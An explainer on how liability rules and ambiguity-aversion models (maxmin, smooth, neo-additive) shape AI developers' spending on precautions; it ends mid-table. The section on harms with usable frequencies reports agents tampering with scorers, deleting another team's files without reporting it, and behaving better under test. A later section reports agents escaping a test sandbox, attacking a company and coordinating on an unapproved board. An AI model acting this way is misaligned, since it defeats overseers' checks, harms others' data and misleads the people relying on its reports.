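# Precaution by AI developers when the probability of harm is unknown

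## What is different when the chance of harm cannot be estimated?

A company that has trained a new AI model must decide how much to spend on making it safe and when it is safe enough to release. Earlier models have given bad advice or deleted files, and the company has some idea how often. For the harm it fears most, there may be no accident record at all. In 2025, several developers tested new models and could not rule out that they would give a novice real help in building a biological weapon. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the companies added safeguards and released the models. No one could tell whether they had added too few safeguards, or more than the danger warranted, because no one had a way to find out how likely the harm was.

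Liability law, which makes people who injure others pay compensation, is one of the main tools for influencing decisions about precaution. Economists have studied since the 1970s how much precaution each liability rule produces. Their central results assume that whoever takes the precautions can estimate the probability of harm, which causes few problems for car accidents but is harder to justify for AI.

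### Risk, ambiguity and unawareness

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, which people often confuse in everyday speech. Risk means that the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known. A champagne maker, for example, cannot tell which bottles will burst in the cellar, but knows from long experience what share will, and can record the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for the position of an entrepreneur launching a product unlike any before it, who can also list what might happen but has no experience from which to estimate the probabilities. Economists now mostly call this ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, meaning that the possible outcomes are known but no single probability for them is defensible.

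A thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg devised in 1961 suggests that the distinction between known and unknown probabilities matters, even though people can always guess an unknown one. A player sees two urns. The first holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The second holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. The player wins $100 for drawing a ball of the right colour. Many people choose the first urn when the winning colour is red, and choose it again when the colour is black. No single probability q of drawing red from the second urn is consistent with both choices. Preferring the first urn for red means that q is below one half. Preferring it for black means that 1 − q is below one half, so q is above one half. This preference for known probabilities over unknown ones, other things equal, is called ambiguity aversion. Economists have since built several formal models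 of it.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa soon objected that the player could toss a coin to choose the colour. The chance of winning from the second urn is then exactly one half, whatever the urn contains, so the aversion to it looks like a mistake. This objection is good for urns but applies poorly to the release of an AI model, because the developer cannot toss a coin to decide whether it gains or loses if the model turns out to be dangerous.

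With either urn, the player at least knows that the ball will be red or black. Unawareness means not having thought of a possible outcome, and so holding no belief about it. When manufacturers took up chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, it had not occurred to them that these chemicals might damage the ozone layer, so they had made no judgment about how likely that was. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the mechanism in 1974. A developer can face risk, ambiguity and unawareness in the same release. A novel failure mode is a way for a model to cause harm that has no record from which anyone could estimate a frequency. The developer may have worried about it for years or never thought of it.

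### The basic accident model

If a model harms someone outside the company, the developer pays for the harm under strict liability, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell below the level a court requires, called the due care standard. Where there is no liability, the victims bear the loss. "Care" in this literature means spending on precautions that lower the probability or size of harm. For an AI developer, these would include paying people to attack the model before release, filtering its answers, monitoring its use, or releasing it to a few customers first.

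The usual way of comparing these rules goes back to John Prather Brown's work of 1973 and to Steven Shavell's in the decade after. Write c for spending on care, h for the size of the harm, and p(c) for the probability of harm, which falls as care rises. The accident problem then costs society

c + p(c)h,

the precautions plus the expected harm. Efficient care is the level of c that makes this sum as small as possible.

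The numbers in this example are invented and describe no real model. Suppose the probability of harm is p = 1/(1 + c), where c is spending on care, and the harm is h = 25, with both c and h in millions of dollars. A developer that takes no care is certain to cause the harm, at a cost of 25. The first million spent on care halves the probability and so reduces expected harm by 12.5. Each later million reduces it by less. The sum of care and expected harm is 3 + 6.25 = 9.25 with care of 3, 4 + 5 = 9 with care of 4, and about 9.17 with care of 5. Efficient care, which minimizes this total, is therefore 4. Calculus gives the same answer, since the slope of the total, 1 − 25/(1 + c)², is zero where 1 + c = 5. At that point, a little more care lowers the probability at a rate of four percentage points per million, and 4% of 25 million is one million, so the next dollar of care prevents a dollar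 of expected harm. Efficient care still leaves a one in five chance of an accident.

| Rule | What the developer pays | Care it chooses | Expected harm, and who bears it | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | c | 0 | 25, victims | 25 |
| Strict liability | c + 25/(1 + c) | 4 | 5, developer | 9 |
| Negligence, standard set at 4 | c if care is 4 or more; otherwise c + 25/(1 + c) | 4 | 5, victims | 9 |

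Strict liability makes the developer's costs equal to society's, so a developer minimising its own costs spends 4 on precautions, which also minimises society's. Under negligence, a developer that spends 4 meets the standard and pays nothing more. If it spends slightly less, it becomes liable for the expected harm and its total cost jumps to about 9. No lower level of care brings the total below that, and spending more than 4 doesn't reduce its liability any further. Both rules therefore lead to care of 4. The remaining expected harm of 5 falls on the developer under strict liability and on those harmed under negligence. This difference doesn't affect care here, but it makes a release look more profitable under negligence.

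All this assumes that the developer can pay the full 25, that it cares only about expected cost, that victims can do nothing to protect themselves, and that the court can observe care accurately. It also assumes that everyone knows p, although who needs to know it depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the developer does the whole calculation, and the court has to establish only the harm and its cause. Under negligence, the court needs to know p to set the standard at 4, while the developer needs to know only the standard. Under either rule, a single figure for p is not enough, because choosing between care of 3 and care of 4 requires knowing how much the fourth million would lower the probability.

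### Harms with a usable frequency

The champagne maker's method can be applied to some of what AI models do wrong. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a measure of how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) cheat on ordinary work. Gray Swan counts the share of runs in which an agent cheated and averages it over 25 scenarios, for 20 models so far. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the two highest rates as 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, told to free up space in a shared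 file store, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

Figures like these come close to what the accident model requires. A developer can change its training, run the same scenarios again and see how far the rate has fallen, which gives part of the curve p(c). The estimates are rough. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, and notes that the testers repeated each variant only five times. But this is ordinary sampling error, which more runs will reduce.

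A cheating rate describes risk within a test, but applying it to real use introduces ambiguity that more runs will not resolve. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found different rates in its cybersecurity evaluations, where GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, as Axios reported in *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI treats these results as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads the runs may miss some attempts. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so good behaviour under test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

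Cheating is also not the same as harm, for which one source of evidence is user reports. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified reports labelled by an AI classifier. The classifier rated 121 of them, or 3.4%, as severe, meaning irreversible or critical damage. That percentage is not a probability of harm, because nobody knows how many times people used these agents without incident or how many bad incidents went unreported. An insurer could still start with such reports, as insurers once did with cars, because the events are frequent and similar enough to build up a record. For deleted files and botched tasks, developers could find the total number of uses in their own logs.

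### Harms without one

No log contains a catastrophe, so estimates rely on expert opinion, which covers nearly the whole range from zero to one. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) compares this with the views of Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has said only "above zero", and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose estimate is above 95%. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, gave no figure that month but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). An older, larger sample seems to show no more agreement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After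 a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high numbers. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the mean was 50.5%.

Some of this spread arises because the experts are not all estimating the same thing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which lists estimates from 10% to 99.9%, notes that many experts give no time frame and that "doom" means extinction to some and permanent loss of power to others. Clearer definitions would narrow the range but are unlikely to eliminate it, because the experts also disagree about how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and no experiment has settled that. Gray Swan can halve its error by running more tests, but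 there is no comparable way to halve the difference between Altman's and Yudkowsky's estimates.

The cases so far involve ambiguity, where the outcome is known but many probabilities for it are defensible. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that frontier AI presents a worse problem, because analysts cannot even list all the events to which they would like to attach probabilities. They contrast this with drug safety. A regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is, how to detect it and how much harm it does, and trials can produce enough cases to estimate how often it occurs. For AI, they divide catastrophic events into those already observed, those that someone has imagined, and those that "God alone knows". They call the inability to list every event "deep ambiguity", which is unawareness in the vocabulary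 above.

Events can move from one class to the next. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal says there were roughly 1,200 agents and that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Safety researchers had written about escapes from test environments for years, though probably few people had imagined the bulletin board. The escape turned an imagined event into an observed one, but a single occurrence is not enough to estimate how often such escapes will happen.

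Carpenter and colleagues want to speed this movement up by having one group write detailed disaster stories and a separate group of insurance underwriters price them. There is a partial precedent in the US terrorism insurance programme, under which insurers have had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. No such attack has ever happened anywhere. The exercise mainly called for the size of the loss, so it shows that professionals can estimate h for an invented event. Estimating p is harder, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method would not eliminate deep ambiguity.

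Their claim about unlistable events also depends on how coarse the list is. They themselves name broad classes such as biological attacks, failures of the power grid and military escalation, and at that level the list may be nearly complete. It is the pathways that escape enumeration. For care this is bad news, because precautions act on pathways: a filter for questions about pathogens does nothing against agents that coordinate on a bulletin board. For compensation it may be less serious, as a victim's losses can be added up whether or not anyone foresaw how they would come about. (How courts treat unforeseen harm is a separate matter.)

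### What a number settles

A forecaster can always give a probability, and many decision theorists would say that a rational one must. Shendruk goes too far in dismissing such estimates as worthless for extinction, "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk's objection is that they lack the kind of record that supports a weather forecast or the odds of a plane crash. But a developer that has to choose this month will act as if it held some probability, whether or not it states one, and writing it down at least lets other people challenge it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* is right that subjective estimates help to set priorities, because someone who sincerely believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe cannot defend spending next to nothing on preventing it.

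An estimate of the probability of harm does not determine how much care to take. Suppose the developer in the example spends 4, and two forecasters both put the chance of harm at 20%. The first believes that p = 1/(1 + c). The second believes that the precautions do not affect the source of the danger, so p is 20% whatever the developer spends. They agree on the probability, but the first recommends care of 4 and the second recommends none. Hubinger's figure has the same limitation. It covers all of AI for a decade, and nobody can derive from it what another million dollars of testing at one company would achieve.

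A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence it rests on. Most people would give one half as the chance of drawing red from either of Ellsberg's urns. But if someone draws ten red balls in a row, putting each one back, the estimate should rise a good deal for the urn whose mix is unknown and stay at one half for the urn known to be half red. Similarly, a developer whose 5% estimate of harm could become 1% or 30% after the next round of tests has much more reason to run those tests before release than a developer whose 5% rests on ten thousand past cases.

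Estimates of the chance of harm are also hard to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that experts have no track record in predicting artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) and that their answers change with the wording of the question. If a court had to set a due care standard for catastrophic harm, one qualified witness might put the chance at 5% and another at 80%. The court could check weather forecasters by looking up how often it rained on the days when each of them said 80%, but it would have no such record for these witnesses.

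## How can a decision without a known probability be modelled?

A developer may have to decide what to do when one expert puts the probability of harm at 10%, another puts it at 30%, and there is no track record by which to judge them. The traditional advice is to average the two figures and treat the average as a known probability. Since the 1980s, economists have developed alternatives for people who distinguish an average of guesses from a measured frequency. Three of these, the maxmin, smooth and neo-additive models, matter most for the study of accidents. They describe decisions in general, so applying them to AI developers is an inference.

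An example with invented numbers shows how the models differ. Suppose a developer under strict liability has taken its precautions and will have to pay $25 million if an accident happens. It has two estimates of the probability of an accident, 0.1 and 0.3, and finds them equally credible. An insurer offers to take over the whole liability for a premium of $6 million. Suppose also that the developer is risk-neutral, so that with a known probability it would care only about expected cost.

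Expected liability is 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 on the lower estimate and 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 on the higher one. An ambiguity-neutral developer averages them, gets 5, and rejects the insurer's offer. It would do the same if it knew that the probability was 0.2.

### Maxmin

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, started from Ellsberg's urns. They suggested that a player who knows nothing about the mix in the second urn has too little information to settle on one probability, and so keeps a set of them. The player judges each option by its expected result under the least favourable probability model in that set, and picks the option for which this result is best. In symbols, the value of an option f is

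V(f) = min E_π[u(f)], over all π in C,

where C is the belief set, π is one of the probability models in it, u(f) is the utility of whatever f brings, and E_π is the expected value calculated with π. For the developer, the least favourable estimate is 0.3. Keeping the liability therefore counts as a cost of 7.5, and insurance at 6 looks cheap.

Maxmin values each bet by the estimate that is worst for that bet, which is different from believing a single worst estimate. A player who thinks that Ellsberg's second urn could hold any mix of red and black balls values a bet on red at zero, because there may be no red balls, and a bet on black at zero, because there may be no black ones, even though the urn cannot lack both. Because the estimate can change from bet to bet, maxmin can explain a pair of choices that no single probability can.

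Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved which patterns of choice the formula describes. Most of their conditions are standard. For example, a person who prefers f to g and g to h must also prefer f to h. The distinctive condition, uncertainty aversion, is that someone indifferent between two bets never ranks a mixture of them below either one. Raiffa's coin toss between red and black is such a mixture. He meant it as an objection to ambiguity aversion, but Gilboa and Schmeidler define ambiguity aversion partly as a liking for such mixtures.

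### The smooth model

Maxmin makes no use of how credible each estimate is. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that does. The decision maker works out the expected utility of an option under each estimate, passes each result through a function φ, and averages the transformed results according to the credibility μ of each estimate:

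V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])].

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary averaging. If φ flattens as it rises, a bad estimate lowers the value by more than an equally good one raises it. The person then dislikes disagreement among the estimates, much as a risk-averse person dislikes a spread of outcomes.

A convenient choice is φ(x) = −(1/k)e^(−kx), where k is the strength of the aversion. Klibanoff and colleagues show that, apart from the straight line, only exponential functions leave every choice unchanged when all outcomes improve by the same amount of utility. With this φ, the developer regards its liability as equivalent to a certain cost L, where

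e^(kL) = ½e^(2.5k) + ½e^(7.5k).

For k = 0.2, the right-hand side is half the sum of 1.649 and 4.482, or 3.065. Taking the natural logarithm and dividing by 0.2 gives L ≈ 5.6. The developer would pay at most 5.6 for insurance, so it would refuse to pay 6.

The extra 0.6 is an ambiguity premium. Franzoni (2015), in *Optimal liability design under risk and ambiguity*, approximates it as half the strength of the aversion to ambiguity, times the variance of the estimates, times the square of the loss. In the example this comes to ½ × 0.2 × 0.01 × 625 = 0.625. The premium rises roughly with the square of the distance between the estimates, so doubling the gap between experts' estimates roughly quadruples the premium.

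A more averse developer comes closer to maxmin. Rearranging the equation for L gives

L = 7.5 + (1/k) ln[½(1 + e^(−5k))].

The quantity in square brackets always lies between one half and one, so its logarithm lies between −0.69 and 0. As k grows, the logarithm divided by k shrinks towards zero, and L rises towards 7.5, the maxmin value. L is about 6.8 when k is 1 and 7.4 when k is 5. The developer begins to accept the premium of 6 when k reaches about 0.36. Klibanoff and colleagues prove in general that maxmin is the limit of the smooth model as ambiguity aversion grows without bound. In the limit, credibility no longer matters. If the developer gave the estimate of 0.3 only a 1% chance of being right, L would still approach 7.5, though k would have to be much larger to bring it close.

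### The neo-additive model

Sometimes a developer has one best estimate and doesn't fully trust it. The neo-additive model, which Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant (2007), in *Choice under uncertainty with the best and worst in mind*, put forward, fits this case. The decision maker starts from the expected result under a single probability model π and gives extra weight to the best and worst things that could happen:

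V(f) = (1 − d)E_π[u(f)] + d[a × worst + (1 − a) × best].

Here d is lack of confidence in π and a is pessimism, both between 0 and 1. If the only outcomes are an accident and no accident, the accident's weight is da + (1 − d)p.

Suppose the developer's best estimate is p = 0.2 and its lack of confidence is d = 0.2. With pessimism of 0.5, the weight on the accident is 0.1 + 0.16 = 0.26 and the weighted liability is 6.5, so the developer buys the insurance. The weighted liability would be 9 with complete pessimism and 4 with complete optimism.

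The accident gets more weight than its estimated probability whenever a is greater than p. Even a very optimistic developer will meet this condition if the accident is rare. If p is one in a thousand, pessimism of 0.1 with the same lack of confidence raises the weight to about 2%, twenty times the estimate. Chateauneuf and colleagues had in mind people who buy lottery tickets and also refuse small risks of loss, which is hard to explain if they weigh outcomes by probability alone.

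A fully pessimistic developer's figure of 9 is higher than the maxmin figure of 7.5 because the pessimist's worst case is an accident, while the worst case under maxmin is a 30% chance of one. The two approaches are more similar than this difference implies. Chateauneuf and colleagues show that their formula also describes someone with a belief set who puts weight a on its least favourable member and 1 − a on its most favourable. With p and d both at 0.2, the accident probabilities in that set range from 0.16 to 0.36.

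### Beliefs and attitudes

| Decision rule | What expresses the ambiguity | What expresses the attitude to it | Cost assigned to the liability | Insures at 6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Nothing | Nothing | 5 | No |
| Maxmin | The belief set | Also the belief set | 7.5 | Yes |
| Smooth, k = 0.2 | The estimates and their credibility | The curve of φ | 5.6 | No |
| Neo-additive, d = 0.2, a = 0.5 | Lack of confidence | Pessimism | 6.5 | Yes |

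Klibanoff and colleagues' main objection to maxmin is that it does not separate a decision maker's beliefs from their attitude to uncertainty. Suppose one developer acts as though the probability of harm could be as high as 0.3 and another as though it could be as high as 0.5. The second may have poorer information, or it may have the same information and be more cautious. A regulator could not tell which from their choices, but would want to know, because better testing might change the behaviour of a poorly informed developer but not that of a cautious one. If the belief set is instead taken to represent only information, every decision maker has the same extreme attitude, and the model cannot show what a moderately averse one would do.

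In the smooth model, new evidence changes the credibility of the estimates but does not change φ. The neo-additive model also has separate terms for confidence and pessimism, but its single number d cannot represent the view that an estimate of 0.3 is credible and one of 0.9 is not.

Nehring (2016) doubts that any such formula reveals what people believe. A theorem like Gilboa and Schmeidler's shows that certain choices look as if they came from taking a minimum over a belief set. This describes the behaviour compactly, but Nehring argues that nobody can infer from behaviour alone what produces it. That is a fair reason not to treat d or k as something measurable inside a company, though the formulas can still help to predict what the company will do.

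### Which estimates belong in the belief set

Maxmin is sensitive to extreme estimates in the belief set. Adding a third estimate of 0.9 raises the cost assigned to the liability from 7.5 to 22.5, even if the developer thinks that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right. With the same 1% chance, the cost rises from 5.6 to about 6.8 under the smooth model with k = 0.2, and from 5 to about 5.2 under averaging. Adding an estimate of 0.2 instead would change nothing under maxmin, because it lies between the two existing estimates.

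Where data exist, a confidence interval can serve as the belief set. A maxmin developer would plan for the top of the interval, which is 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. Someone still has to pick the confidence level, and a higher level widens the interval and makes the developer more cautious.

For catastrophes, a developer has no sample to limit which estimates it includes in the set. If it included every expert's estimate of the chance of extinction, it would act on Yudkowsky's, which is above 95%, and its decision would stay the same even if all the other experts changed their minds. To exclude Yudkowsky's estimate, it would need a reason to find it less credible than the rest. A developer using maxmin therefore still has to weigh the estimates when deciding which to include, although it doesn't have to weigh them once they are in the set.

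The smooth model makes this weighing explicit. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager who asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed and has a view on how far to trust each one. These degrees of trust are probabilities too, so a developer that can't defend a single figure for the chance of an accident may find it no easier to defend a 50% chance that one expert is right and the other wrong.

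### When new evidence upsets a plan

In all these examples the developer decides once. It is harder to be consistent when evidence arrives between making a plan and carrying it out, and *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2009) makes this its main objection to the whole approach. An earlier draft uses the example of an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. The prize is 10.

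A maxmin player first compares a bet that wins on red or yellow with one that wins on black or yellow. The chance of red or yellow is known to be two thirds, so that bet is worth 6.67. The chance of black or yellow could be as low as one third, if there are no yellow balls, so that bet is worth 3.33. The player therefore plans to bet on red or yellow.

Someone now draws a ball, announces that it is not yellow, and lets the player reconsider. The player updates each estimate by the ordinary rules of probability. If the urn has no red balls, the drawn ball must be black, so in the worst case a bet on red is worth nothing. If all 80 unknown balls are red, the chance of black is 40 in 120, so a bet on black is worth at least 3.33, and the player switches to black.

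Yet both bets would have won on yellow, so the announcement removed the same winning colour from each. A player with a single probability for each colour would never have switched. The maxmin player preferred the bet on red or yellow because fewer red balls meant more yellow ones, so the two uncertainties cancelled out. Once yellow was ruled out, only the uncertainty about red remained.

Such a reversal can cost money. If the plan to bet on red or yellow carries a small entry fee, the player pays it and then switches to the black-or-yellow bet, which was available at the start without a fee.

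There are several ways to prevent this, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein find fault with each. A player who foresees the switch can refuse to hear the announcement, and would give up as much as 3.33, a third of the prize, to avoid hearing it. A player who resolves to stick to the plan will sometimes bet on red after paying an earlier cost and on black after not paying it, although the bet can no longer affect that cost. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff suggested discarding, after the announcement, whichever estimates would cause the switch, which in this case are those with fewer than 20 red balls. But the player then draws different conclusions from the same news depending on what it had planned to do.

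Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed another remedy in 2003, choosing a belief set that fits the order in which information will arrive. Maxmin then never leads to a reversal. But in this urn, the player would have to treat the share of black balls as anything from one ninth to one, even though it knows the share is one third.

The smooth model has a similar problem, because Al-Najjar and Weinstein's argument applies to any rule that permits Ellsberg's choices and treats them as rational. An ambiguity-averse AI developer could be in the player's position if it announced before a test what it would do after each possible result. Once it saw the result, it might prefer to do something else. If it foresaw this, it might prefer not to run the test.

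### Is ambiguity aversion a mistake?

As Franzoni recalls, Ellsberg held that people who notice ambiguity aversion in themselves do not want to correct it, whereas they usually correct an arithmetic error when someone points it out. Gilboa and Schmeidler later proposed a general test along these lines, under which a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after hearing an analysis of the decision.

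Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept the test and argue that ambiguity aversion fails it. They say people stand by Ellsberg's choices on reflection only while they think about a single draw. Anyone who learns that the same preferences lead to paying to avoid information, or to throwing away an entry fee, ought to be embarrassed. They attribute the experimental results to a habit from ordinary life, where it is sensible to be wary of a bet on unknown odds because the person offering it may well have rigged them. People carry this habit into laboratories, where nobody can change the urn after they choose a colour.

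This explanation leaves some room for caution about AI. Al-Najjar and Weinstein agree that aversion to unknown odds is rational when an opponent can manipulate them. People who want to misuse an AI system look for its weakest safeguard, so the odds of misuse depend partly on what the developer has done. An accident with no adversary is more like a draw from the urn, because no opponent is manipulating the odds.

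*Decision theory under uncertainty* (Etner, Jeleva and Tallon, 2009) counted this dispute among the field's "hot debates", and several theorists replied in the journal *Economics and Philosophy* the same year. Marciano Siniscalchi argued that the strange behaviour reflects trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and Schmeidler questioned the alternative of choosing a single probability. They wrote that any such choice is arbitrary without information, and that admitting this can be more rational than pretending to know. They held that rationality requires reasons for beliefs as well as consistency among choices, and that a person sometimes cannot have both.

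Gilboa and other co-authors developed the idea in *Objective and Subjective Rationality*. They call a choice objectively rational if the person can convince others that it is right, which means it does at least as well as the alternative under every estimate in the belief set. A choice is subjectively rational if others cannot convince the person that it is wrong, and maxmin represents this weaker standard. In the insurance example, buying cover is objectively rational at any premium up to 2.5, and refusing it is objectively rational from 7.5 upwards. Between those figures, which option is cheaper depends on the estimate, so if the developer pays 6, neither it nor its shareholders can prove whether that was the right choice.

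The critics have a strong case against using maxmin for a long series of decisions without some way to handle new evidence, but their case for going back to a single probability is weaker. A developer that settles on 0.2 because it lies halfway between two guesses will never reverse its plans as the urn player does, but this consistency is no evidence that 0.2 is right.

The answer matters for liability law. Franzoni treats ambiguity aversion as reasonable doubt about one's own estimates, so the premium of 0.6 in the smooth example is a real cost, and society gains if the law shifts the uncertainty to someone who minds it less. If Al-Najjar and Weinstein are right, the premium is a mistake, and the law should try to get the developer to act as if the liability cost 5.

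## Does strict liability produce too little care or too much?

A developer that dislikes ambiguity treats its possible liability as a bigger cost than a developer that simply averages its estimates does. In some economic models of strict liability, it therefore spends more on precautions, but in others it spends less. The result in these models depends much more on how much another unit of care would help if the developer's worst estimate were correct than on how bad that estimate is.

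### Same fears, different care

In the running example, harm costs 25, the probability of harm is 1/(1 + c), and efficient care is 4, with all amounts in millions of dollars. The numbers are still invented. Suppose now that the developer has two equally credible estimates of the probability, and that they average 1/(1 + c) at every level of care. Many pairs have that average, including these:

- Set A: 0.5/(1 + c) or 1.5/(1 + c)
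- Set B: 1.5/(1 + c) − 0.2 or 0.2 + 0.5/(1 + c)

A developer with set A doesn't know how big the danger is, but believes that precautions remove the same share of it either way. A developer with set B doesn't know how much of the danger its precautions can reach. On its pessimistic estimate, a 20% chance of harm would remain however much it spent. (Set B works only for care between 0.25 and 6.5. Outside that range one of its estimates is above one or below zero.)

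At care of 4, both sets give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, so two developers that had each spent 4 would pay the same for insurance, but they would disagree about whether to spend more. On the pessimistic estimate in set A, further care lowers the probability by six percentage points per million spent, which saves 1.5 million in expected liability. On the pessimistic estimate in set B, it lowers the probability by two points per million, which saves half a million.

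A maxmin developer with set A therefore minimises

c + 25 × 1.5/(1 + c).

The slope is zero where (1 + c)² = 37.5, which gives care of 5.12. With set B it minimises

c + 25 × [0.2 + 0.5/(1 + c)],

and (1 + c)² = 12.5 gives care of 2.54. The fixed 0.2 adds 5 to the developer's costs at every level of care, so it has no influence on the choice. (Below care of 1.5 the two estimates in set B change places and the other one is worse, but the developer's costs are still falling there, so it does not stop.)

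The smooth model also raises care with set A and lowers it with set B, but by less. With ambiguity aversion of k = 0.2 and care of 4, the developer acts as if the pessimistic estimate had a weight of 0.73 instead of 0.5. Further care is then worth 0.73 × 1.5 + 0.27 × 0.5 = 1.23 per million spent with set A, and 0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 1.5 = 0.77 with set B. Care settles at about 4.5 with set A and 3.45 with set B.

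| Decision rule | Care with set A (danger of unknown size) | Care with set B (precautions of unknown reach) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 4 | 4 |
| Smooth, k = 0.2 | 4.5 | 3.45 |
| Maxmin | 5.12 | 2.54 |

Making the pessimistic estimate worse does not necessarily change any of this. If the pessimistic estimate in set B were 0.3 higher at every level of care, it would be 60% at care of 4, but the developer would still choose 2.54 under maxmin. Under the smooth model, a worse estimate gets more weight, so care would move further from 4 in the same direction as before. If the two estimates were instead 1/(1 + c) − 0.1 and 1/(1 + c) + 0.1, more care would reduce both equally, and the developer would stay at 4 under either rule.

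Whether spending 2.54 on care is too little depends on which estimate is right. If the average is right, care and expected harm total 9.61, compared with a minimum of 9. If the pessimistic estimate is right, 2.54 is the best choice. If the optimistic estimate is right, the total is 8.14, but spending 5.12 would have reduced it to 6.25. The maxmin developer avoids wasting money on precautions that might not work, but leaves in place a danger it might have been able to reduce.

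A lemma in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* (Alary, Gollier and Treich, 2012) gives the general version of this result. It uses the smooth model and starts from the level of effort that an ambiguity-neutral person would choose, where the average benefit of a little more effort equals its cost. Ambiguity aversion shifts weight towards the estimates under which the person is worse off. This increases effort if effort does more good under those estimates, and reduces it if effort does less good there. If the pattern is mixed, the answer depends on how credible each estimate is.

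### Preventing an accident or limiting the damage

In 1972, Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size. *The impact of ambiguity and prudence on prevention decisions* (Berger, 2015) gives driving lessons and burglar alarms as examples of self-protection, and airbags and sprinkler systems as examples of self-insurance.

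Precautions that limit the size of a loss work like those in set A. Suppose the probability of an accident is either 0.1 or 0.3, regardless of care, and care of c reduces the harm to 125/(1 + c), which is 25 when c is 4. Expected liability is then 12.5/(1 + c) or 37.5/(1 + c), as in set A, so care again rises to 4.5 or 5.12. Similarly, a sprinkler is worth more in a house that is more likely to catch fire, so an owner who fears that fire is likely will want a better one.

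Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, showed that ambiguity aversion raises spending on limiting a loss when a person either suffers the loss or doesn't. Alary and colleagues extended this result to many possible outcomes, when only one has an ambiguous probability and the others keep fixed odds relative to each other. Ambiguity aversion then raises spending on limiting the loss in the ambiguous outcome if that outcome is worse for the person than the others taken together.

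The proviso matters if the ambiguous outcome is mild. A developer might expect an incident, either a small data leak or something far worse, without knowing the odds of the leak. A higher chance of the leak means a lower chance of the disaster, so the estimate under which leaks are common is the more favorable one. An ambiguity-averse developer gives that estimate less weight and therefore spends less on limiting the damage from leaks.

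For precautions that lower the probability of a loss, the results conflict. Alary and colleagues find that ambiguity aversion reduces these precautions if effort lowers every estimate of the probability by the same number of percentage points, or lowers the higher estimates by fewer points. If the reductions are equal, a risk-neutral developer would stay at 4, as in the example with 0.1 added and subtracted. A risk-averse one would do less, because precautions cost money whether or not the loss occurs, and spending a dollar hurts more after a loss. Giving extra weight to the loss therefore makes the cost of the precautions hurt more, while their benefit stays the same.

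Snow reached the opposite result by assuming that effort reduces every estimate by the same percentage, as in set A. If effort halves the probability, it removes 15 percentage points from an estimate of 0.3 but only 5 from an estimate of 0.1. Effort therefore looks more useful under the higher estimate, and this outweighs the greater loss of utility from paying for it.

*The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* (Berger, 2014) instead considers the common case of a precaution taken years before the loss it is meant to prevent, as when someone takes up sport in youth to avoid heart disease in old age. The person's wealth is certain when they pay for the precaution, so fear of the later loss does not make the payment hurt more. Only the benefit of effort is ambiguous. Equal reductions then leave effort unchanged if the person's aversion to ambiguity is constant, as it is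 under maxmin. They raise effort if the aversion weakens as the person becomes better off, because this gives the person an extra motive to provide for the future, much like the motive for precautionary saving.

| Source | What care does | Main conditions | Effect of ambiguity aversion on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Limits the loss | Two outcomes; care paid in the same period as the loss | Raises it |
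| Snow | Lowers every estimated probability by the same percentage | Same | Raises it |
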